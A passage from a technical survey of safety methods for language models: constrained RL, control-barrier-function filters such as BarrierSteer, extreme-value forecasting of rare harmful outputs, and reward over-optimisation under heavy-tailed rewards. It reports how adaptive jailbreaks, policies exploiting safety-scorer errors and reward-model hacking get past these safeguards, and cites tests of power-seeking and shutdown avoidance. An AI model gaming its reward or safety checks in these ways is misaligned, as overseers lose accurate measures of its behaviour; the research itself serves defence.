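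Newer training algorithms can also disable the multiplier by accident. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular form of RL, samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, points out what this does when the reward on a harmful prompt is

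$$1 - (1 + \lambda)\,p,$$

where $p$ is a scorer's estimate of the probability that the answer gives harmful help. The factor $1 + \lambda$ appears in both the differences and the standard deviation, so it cancels out. In Han's tests on a model with 2 billion parameters that handles images and text, $\lambda$ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers to new adversarial prompts were harmful, against 8.9% for training without any limit. One remedy, which *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) had proposed, is to standardise the reward and the cost separately before combining them.

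### A cost that comes from a learned score

In Safety Gym, the simulator detects when a robot touches a hazard, but a language model's cost comes from another model, which makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues' cost model matched the annotators' safety labels on 95.6% of test answers in the first round, but on only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two.

A controller cannot correct an error in its own sensor. If a thermostat's thermometer reads 3° too high, even perfect control will leave the room 3° too cold. Han states the same relation for training. If a scorer overstates the frequency of an event by $b$ and the limit is $\varepsilon$, a controller that settles between its minimum and maximum holds the true frequency at $\varepsilon - b$. This is true even if the scorer ranks answers well, because good ranking doesn't guarantee an accurate average.

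Han's experiment limited harmful help and refusals of harmless requests to 10% each. The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the refusal limit would have required a real rate of −6%. The penalty on refusals therefore kept rising, even though the real rate was around 2%, and this made the limit on harm harder to meet. With separate standardisation but uncorrected scores, 7.6% of answers to new adversarial prompts were harmful. Han then used labelled training answers to convert the scores into realistic frequencies, which reduced harmful answers to 4.8%. The refusal rate on 100 new harmless prompts was 4.0%, compared with 1.3% for training without a limit.

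The limit applied only to training prompts. On new prompts, models trained with calibrated scores and limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harmful answers 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% of the time. Stricter limits therefore helped, but the model trained with the 5% limit still exceeded it. Han used one small model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger systems, though the algebra behind them does.

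Calibration corrects the average error on answers like those in the labelled sample. It offers less protection against a policy that learns to produce the answers a scorer misjudges. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines a related problem in systems that generate many answers, discard those a learned safety filter rejects and keep the one with the highest reward. The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and selecting for the highest reward can make those answers more likely to be chosen. Such errors matter whenever a developer uses a learned cost, even if the model is not released until training ends.

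### Average limits and worst cases

Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. That is difficult to enforce with RL, which works with averages, so they limited the average cost instead. Very safe answers can then offset dangerous ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average, −2.5, satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

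They also found this problem in actual training, with a model whose average cost was already under the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their alternative counts every negative cost as zero, so the two answers in the example average 2.5 and break the limit. Training with this rule reduced the number of unsafe answers.

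Under the stricter rule, the rectified cost can never be negative, so with a limit of zero the ordinary update can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. The multiplier was attractive because it could relax once the answers became safe, but here it stays high. The rule also covers only the prompts and answers that come up in training.

Another option is to give every harmful answer a cost of 1 and every harmless answer a cost of 0, as Han's frequency limits do in effect. The average cost is then the share of harmful answers, and safe answers cannot have negative costs that offset harmful ones. But this cost ignores severity, and any limit above zero permits some harmful answers. A model that receives a million harmful requests a day and complies with 0.1% of them gives a thousand harmful answers a day.

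The average cost can fall while the highest costs rise. In one robot task in *Saute RL*, PID control reduced the average cost from 19.9, with no limit, to 13.7, but the cost that only the worst 1% of runs exceeded rose from 68 to 83. A developer worried about such runs can instead limit CVaR or the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole cost distributions and penalises a model whose costs tend to be higher than those of a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit, and replaces that limit with a statistical guarantee.

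For a language model, a limit on average cost is reasonable for frequent, minor faults such as needless refusals, because their total matters more than any single one. It is a poor safeguard against rare answers that could help someone kill people, even if the public has no access to the model during training.

### Violations during training

Overshoot matters a lot for a physical robot, because every violation during training may damage the machine or its surroundings. Developers normally train language models before release, when the output mostly goes only to scoring models and annotators. A harmful answer at this stage is a data point, and may even be a useful one. The main benefit of PID control, fewer violations during training, is therefore worth much less for language models. Oscillation can still cause trouble if training stops while the cost is high, but a developer can test several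 saved versions and choose a safer one.

The situation is different if the model learns from live users, or if an agent can reach real accounts and software during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses such cases with a stronger requirement: every policy that runs during training, including the slightly altered versions the algorithm tries out to collect feedback, must satisfy the limits.

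The controller stops operating after release because $\lambda$, the weight on the cost, exists only in the training objective. Nothing raises it if users send prompts that the training data did not cover. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

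## Control barrier functions applied to language models

To protect a machine while it is running, control engineers often leave its controller unchanged and place a safety filter between the controller and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action and changes it only if it would lead to danger. Control barrier functions are a standard way to build such filters, and since 2024 several groups have tried to apply them to language models.

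### Filters for machines with known dynamics

Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall, with a line painted just in front of the wall that it must not cross. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the cart's state $x$ that is positive where the cart is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Here $h$ can simply be the distance to the line in metres. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form the safe set, and the filter enforces the barrier condition at every step:

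$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t).$$

This $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the discount factor in RL. If $h$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the next value must be at least 0.6, and the one after that at least 0.45. The cart can keep approaching the line, but only in smaller and smaller steps, so it never crosses. Engineers call such a set forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside.

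The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action $u_{\text{prop}}$ that keeps the condition true:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(x_t,u)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t),$$

where $f$ again describes how the system responds to an action. At $h = 0.8$, if the controller proposes moving 0.5 metres towards the wall, the filter cuts the move to 0.2 metres. A move of 0.1 metres goes through unchanged.

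The proof requires a correct $f$, and every state in the safe set must have at least one action that satisfies the condition. For a real car, distance to the wall alone fails the second requirement. A car one metre from the wall at 30 metres per second has a positive distance, but no brake can stop it in time. The engineer therefore subtracts the braking distance, so that the safe set contains only states from which the car can still stop.

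A barrier function only keeps a system within a region, leaving the controller free to take any action inside it, whereas a Lyapunov function keeps the system near a target.

### From vehicles to text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare a growing text to the path of a vehicle and harmful content to an obstacle. Their filter acts on the next token the model predicts. An earlier version, *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024), used Llama 3 to write the text and RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to help steer it. Other researchers apply the filter to the model's hidden state, the list of numbers, reflecting the text so far, that a layer computes at each token.

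| Part of the method | Vehicle | Filter on text | Filter on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | The text so far | Numbers inside the network |
| Action | Steering and braking | Choice of the next token | A change to those numbers |
| Dynamics $f$ | Physics | Adding the token to the text | The network's own computation and the choice of token |
| Barrier $h$ | Distance minus braking distance | A classifier's score for the text | A classifier's score for the hidden state |

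For a filter on text, the dynamics are known exactly, since the next state is the old text plus one token. The hard part is $h$, which a trained classifier has to estimate because nobody can measure how far a half-finished sentence is from causing harm. Checking the condition in advance also takes time, because the classifier has to score the text that each candidate token would produce. Running a classifier on hidden states takes much less compute, but the dynamics are then harder to describe.

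### How BarrierSteer works

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, present a filter on hidden states called BarrierSteer. It leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and works in five steps:

1. The team ran nine kinds of attack on a chat model, using 320 harmful requests, and recorded the hidden state at layer 20 for every token of the answers. An existing classifier labelled each whole answer as safe or unsafe, and every token in the answer got the same label. This produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model.
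2. Four small neural networks learned to turn a hidden state into a score. Training pushed all four scores above zero for safe states and at least one below zero for unsafe states.
3. A formula combines the scores $h_1, \dots, h_K$ into one barrier, where $\kappa$ controls the smoothing:

$$h(x) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa h_k(x)}.$$

4. While the model writes, the filter computes the scores at each token. If none is negative, it does nothing.
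5. Otherwise, the filter treats the latest movement, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, as the proposed action. It finds the closest $u$ that satisfies $\nabla h(x_t)^\top u + \alpha\,h(x_t) \ge 0$ and replaces the hidden state with $x_{t-1} + u$.

The combined barrier never exceeds the lowest score, and it is close to that score when $\kappa$ is large. So if the combined barrier is at least zero, all the individual scores are too. A short formula gives $u$ directly, so the last step needs no search. The correction cancels the part of the latest movement that lowered the barrier and adds a push that grows with $\alpha$.

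BarrierSteer intervenes only after a score turns negative, whereas the cart's filter acts before the cart reaches the line. If the barrier fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in one step, the cart's filter would intervene, but BarrierSteer would not because 0.1 is still positive. Once a score is negative, by the theorem of Tran and colleagues, a correction multiplies the violation by at most $e^{-\alpha}$, a reduction of at least about 10% at $\alpha = 0.1$. They acknowledge that a corrected state can still lie outside the safe set.

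### Safety, usefulness and speed

The team tested the filter on 80 harmful requests kept out of training. The table shows percentages without and with BarrierSteer. Standard attacks are the nine kinds used in training, while adaptive attacks search for prompts that work against the model with the filter on.

| Model | Successful standard attacks | Successful adaptive attacks | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
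|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer did much better on standard attacks than SaP, the most similar earlier method, which uses straight boundaries between safe and unsafe states. With SaP, 5% to 24% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The direction of the correction also matters. When BarrierSteer's detector was used on Gemma with a push to the hidden state in a fixed direction, 12.5% or 18.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of push. The paper does not compare BarrierSteer with what would be the easiest use of the detector, simply ending the answer when a score turns negative.

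It is doubtful that the method protects Gemma against adaptive attacks. The 53% attack success rate has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs, and it is the best result from seven settings of $\alpha$. At the other six, between 64% and 73% of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 70% against the unprotected model.

Tran and colleagues say the models remained useful, and this was mostly true on general knowledge questions. But Qwen solved only about half as many maths problems with the filter. Reducing $\alpha$ to a tenth did not help, and three other methods that edit hidden states caused a similar drop. A higher $\alpha$ makes the trade-off much worse. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen cut successful adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 29.4% to 76.9% and the general knowledge score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. The main text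 gives $\alpha = 0.01$ for the results in the table, but the appendix shows that the figures for every model except Qwen come from $\alpha = 0.1$.

Each correction by the filter took 2.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200 chip, compared with 191 for SaP. Generating a set of test answers with Qwen took 35.3 seconds without either method, 39.4 seconds with the filter (12% longer) and 102 seconds with SaP.

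Developers can also train barriers separately and combine them later. In another test on Qwen, the team trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14. For the combined barrier, Tran and colleagues chose $\kappa = 0.01$ so that the correction would take more categories into account. But at this $\kappa$, the combined barrier is roughly the average score minus $\ln(14)/0.01$, or about 264. Unless the individual scores are in the hundreds, the filter therefore calculates a very large violation and applies a very strong correction. At $\kappa = 50$, where this offset almost disappears, 7.6% of answers were harmful. The stronger correction may also have made harmless answers worse, but the test counted only harmful ones.

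### Whether the dynamics fit

On the cart, each step starts where the last one ended, so a guarantee for one step extends to the whole trip. BarrierSteer assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the filter specifies. This is true at the moment of the edit, because the filter overwrites the state directly. But the remaining layers then process the edited state, the model picks a token, and the network computes a new hidden state from the longer text. The filter's equations don't limit how far this new state can be from the old one, so the barrier function's value could drop from 0.5 to −2 in a single token.

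Tran and colleagues reply that they use the assumption only to choose the direction of one small step, and that the filter checks again at every token. They add that similar approximations have worked in diffusion models, which are commonly used to generate images. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a practical tool, and the tests support it. But it doesn't restore the guarantee for a whole answer, because that guarantee requires a correct description of what happens between checks.

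Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) model the dynamics in more detail in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, a paper for the Conference on Decision and Control. They describe the network with differential equations in which the state is the tokens' internal representations. Time in these equations corresponds to depth in the network, so the representations change from layer to layer. The filter changes only the first token and the classifier reads only the last, so a change must pass through the attention layers before it affects the score, much as a car's accelerator changes its speed before its position. They prove that, under mild assumptions, almost any safety score can serve as a barrier function for these equations, and say that their approach need not change the language model's original behaviour much.

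A system that satisfies an ordinary barrier condition can still come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error is enough to push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum distance $\varepsilon$ to the same model of the network. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, for example

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon},$$

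which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 0.4 at $h = 0.3$, 2.4 at $h = 0.11$ and 4.6 at $h = 0.101$. The filter keeps $V$ from growing beyond a fixed bound, so $h$ can never reach $\varepsilon$. If $h$ drops below a chosen target, the filter also brings it back up at an exponential rate.

They tested both filters on a toy network with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 trials, neither filter let $h$ fall below zero. The median closest approach to the boundary was 0.08 with the ordinary barrier and 0.34 with the new one. However, the new filter broke its own margin in 1.3% of trials, probably because the computer updates the filter at intervals while the proof assumes continuous updates. The new filter's corrections were also about 56 times as strong as the ordinary filter's on average. When they added disturbances designed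 to cause failure, the ordinary filter let $h$ fall below zero in 55% of trials and the new one in 18%. With disturbances twice as large, these figures rose to 78% and 65%.

Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models. Real models have a finite number of discrete layers and sample their tokens, and the equations describe neither feature. The proof also allows corrections of any size, and it covers only prompts that start far enough from the boundary and are not approaching it too fast. BarrierSteer works on real models, but its dynamics are unrealistic. The two filters with more careful dynamics have proofs only for an idealised network.

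### Harmful text inside the safe set

Even with a perfect model of the dynamics, the theorems protect only the set of states that the classifier $h$ scores as safe. If $h$ gives a harmful text a positive score, that text lies inside the safe set, so the filter leaves it alone and the theorem still holds. Engineers can check a car's distance sensor with a tape measure, but they can check a harm classifier only against another judgement about what counts as harmful.

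Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee, since that would require a classifier that is right about every possible prompt and answer. They also point out that a hidden state can look safe at layer 20 while the later layers still turn it into harmful text. In their tests, the classifier that labelled the training data also counted successful attacks, so any kind of harm it misses would be absent from both the barrier and the measured failure rate. Some attacks still succeeded against the protected models. These failures could come from wrong scores or from corrections that were too weak, but the success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

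The safety margin of Singh and colleagues could help with small classifier errors. Their filter needs a smooth classifier, so it may have to use a smooth copy of the real one. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than $\eta$, and the filter keeps the copy's score at or above $\varepsilon$, then the real classifier's score stays at or above $\varepsilon - \eta$. The same reasoning would apply to the gap between a classifier and human judgement if anyone could bound that gap. But the bound has to hold for every state, including those an attacker looks for, and an average error rate on test data is weak evidence about those states.

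### Recovering instead of refusing

For an AI agent that acts in the world, outcomes are sometimes a better basis for defining safety than a score for the agent's text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define failure by outcomes such as a collision or an overspent budget. They also argue that refusing to act is not always safe. For example, an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by doing nothing.

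Their filter, ReGuard, estimates a safety value instead of using a barrier function:

$$V(x) = \max_\pi\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(x_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the current distance from failure. The formula takes the closest approach to failure under the best possible policy. For the car one metre from the wall, $\ell$ is still positive but $V$ is negative, because no policy can prevent the crash. This plays the same role as subtracting the braking distance, but a model learns it from experience in a simulator. The team trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters to estimate the safety value of each action. If the agent's proposed action has a negative value, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

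When ReGuard chose every action in a driving simulation described entirely in text, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with access to the simulation's exact state succeeded in 85.2% of runs, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5%. A filter that stops the agent when it detects danger had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation before the crash, but it did not help agents reach the goal more often.

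The other tests give weaker evidence. In a shopping task with a $50 budget, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting points, the same number as GPT-4o. In another driving task, it gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver and raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. But its prompt already contained the correct action, so this measured its ability to persuade the driver, not its ability to judge the danger.

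ReGuard's estimates are also too optimistic. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt would have failed. The formula for $V$ describes an ideal filter, which training only approximates, so the learned filter lacks the ideal one's guarantee. Training also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably. Developers can build one for a shopping cart, but the harm from instructions for a weapon depends on what a person does with them later.

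Control engineers who use language models in physical systems usually don't let them make the fast decisions. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which the language model adjusts goals or settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller runs the machine at millisecond intervals. Because engineers know the machine's dynamics, they can protect it with barrier functions and treat the language model's mistakes as an outside disturbance. Du and Chan consider the lack of stability proofs based on Lyapunov functions the main open problem for such systems. Their template for such a proof requires a limit on how often the language model makes errors above any given size. They acknowledge that large errors may be more common than a bell curve would suggest, and anyone using the template would have to estimate the probability of these errors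 for each model.

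## Extreme value theory and failures too rare to test for

The probability of a very rare error is hard to estimate. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. So at 95% confidence, the developer can only rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. As a rule of thumb, $n$ tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above one in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

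People send popular language models billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses the model.

### Extrapolating from the largest values

Hydrologists, insurers and banks also have to plan for events more extreme than any in their records. A dike may have to withstand a flood that comes once in 10,000 years, but the records cover about a century. Insurers have to price claims larger than any they have paid, and banks need capital for losses they have never had. All three use extreme value theory, which estimates the probability of unseen extremes from only the largest values in the data.

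The theory works because tails resemble one another more than whole distributions do. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after rescaling, there are only three shapes it can take: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. A related result describes the values above a high threshold $u$:

$$P(Z > u + y \mid Z > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi\, y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

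Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how heavy the tail is. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail (Fréchet), and a negative $\xi$ means there is a highest possible value (Weibull). At $\xi = 0$, the Gumbel case, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, so each extra metre of water divides the probability by the same factor.

Suppose a river exceeds 4 metres once in 10 years and 5 metres once in 100 years. With $\xi = 0$, every tenfold increase in rarity adds one metre, so the 10,000-year flood is 7 metres. With $\xi = 0.2$, it is about 9.1 metres. Both values of $\xi$ fit the 10-year and 100-year levels, and a century of data may not be enough to choose between them.

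The usual version of the theory assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution. The data must also reach far enough into the tail for the limiting shape to apply, and the theorem gives no general rule for how far that is.

### From safe answers to probabilities

A thousand safe answers have no largest value to extrapolate from, because each test only records that nothing happened. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how likely each query was to go wrong. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability, $p$. Their forecast has four steps:

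1. Draw a test set of queries, typically 100 to 1,000, and estimate $p$ for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. A straight line is what the Gumbel case predicts.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back into a probability.

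So $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. Then $-\log_{10} p$ has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the method predicts a chance of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

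Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape by analogy with training. A model's prediction error falls along a power law as training continues, and they suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a similar kind of optimisation. They leave it to future work to test which of the three shapes fits each dataset.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose $p$ exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one reply,

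$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. For example, if each of a million independent queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

The main tests concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote up to 100,000 queries meant to elicit them. The team measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of these tests, the harmful output was a fixed sentence containing a relevant fact, or one keyword in that sentence, because a single pass through the network gives the exact probability of a given text. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude,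 so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Test queries | Forecast for | Error, line through top ten | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the fixed sentence | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to produce the keyword | 100–1,000 | up to 100,000 queries | 0.8 | 3.7 |
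| Chance of the fixed sentence at least once | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a release decision. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets helped, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating the danger is better than underestimating it, although the overestimates grow as the method forecasts further ahead.

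A smaller experiment came closer to measuring actual harm. The team drew 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But these probabilities were much higher, so there was less room to miss by a large factor. Forecasts of whether the highest probability would pass 50% were right three times out of four.

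Jones and colleagues also looked for misaligned actions by ordinary assistants. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

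None of these forecasts extends more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and a line through ten points may have the wrong slope. Jones and colleagues nonetheless argue that reaching billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on the same plot.

### Measuring the chance of a harmful answer

Fixed sentences are a crude proxy for harmful output because a model can give the same instructions in thousands of ways. Counting harmful answers directly takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) put 313 openly harmful requests to five models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74% of the requests produced at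 least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, they use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They create an unsafe version of the model by weakening the direction in its internal activations that corresponds to refusing. This version gives harmful answers often, and a weight corrects for the exaggeration:

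$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i),$$

where $\pi$ is the original model, $q$ is the unsafe one, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is $0.5/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000. The unsafe model provides about 250 harmful answers in 500 draws, while the original would probably provide none.

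RePULSe, described earlier, also uses a second model to find bad answers, but for training. For measurement, the unsafe model has to stay close to the original, because otherwise a few answers with huge weights would dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' word probabilities, switch from the unsafe model to the original partway through an answer, and search for the settings that give estimates that vary least.

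The results matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, since direct sampling with 10,000 answers would find only about one failure at that rate. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have, and it misses any harm that the automated judge misses.

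Angell and colleagues then asked Grok-3, another language model, to rephrase the requests. It refused four and rewrote each of the other 309 25 times, for a total of 7,725 queries. The rewrites could greatly change the risk, even though they were not attempts to trick the model being tested. The chance that Phi-4 would help with one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% after a light rewording.

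They randomly assigned 30% of the rewrites to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set, and predicted the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries would be riskier than a threshold $\tau$:

$$P\big(\max_i p_i > \tau\big) = 1 - F(\tau)^n,$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries at or below the threshold. If one query in 1,000 is above it, the chance for 1,000 new queries is 63%. The predictions followed the actual results closely at several thresholds, but the paper shows this in a plot and gives no numerical error.

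This test is easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the deployment set is little more than twice as large as the evaluation set and a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both. The formula also relies on the observed shares and doesn't fit a tail, so it gives a probability of zero for any risk above the highest one in the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the extreme-value forecast, which would replace the fixed sentences with a broader measure of harm.

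### Heavy tails in the reward

Extremes at the other end of the scale can also cause trouble, when a reward model gives a worthless answer an enormous score. In RLHF, the KL penalty is meant to limit such errors by keeping the policy close to the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty may fail to do this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

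The reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the real value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a policy with an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the original model below $\varepsilon$.

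To construct such a policy, leave the original model almost unchanged, but with probability $c/t$ have it give an answer that scores above $t$. These answers add at least about $c$ to the average reward, however large $t$ is. Raising $t$ makes them rarer, and the KL penalty depends on how often the policy gives them and on the logarithm of how unusual they are. With $c = 10$, the divergence is as follows for two kinds of tail:

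| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | KL if the tail is $t^{-3}$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy keeps its 10 points of reward while the penalty falls almost to zero. If the extreme scores come from error and real value has a light tail, the average real value is no higher than the original model's, because nearly all answers are unchanged.

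If the real value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the average real value grow without bound. This can fail if $V$ and $X$ are not independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but are large only for mediocre answers, so selecting for very high reward yields mediocre answers.

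The theorem proves that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence will more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty, which may still improve real value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, where they think the average real value probably ends up close to the original model's. Capping the reward prevents the problem, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

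### Evidence from reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly resembled a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13.35 units while raising average reward by about 0.02 points.

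So the catastrophic case didn't appear in these models. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and the search covered a tiny fraction of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The result also leaves over-optimisation unexplained, since it still happens with reward models that lack heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and real value are not independent.

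Heavy tails can appear when someone attacks the reward model. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates. Such sequences can be nonsense when decoded into text. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

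They propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

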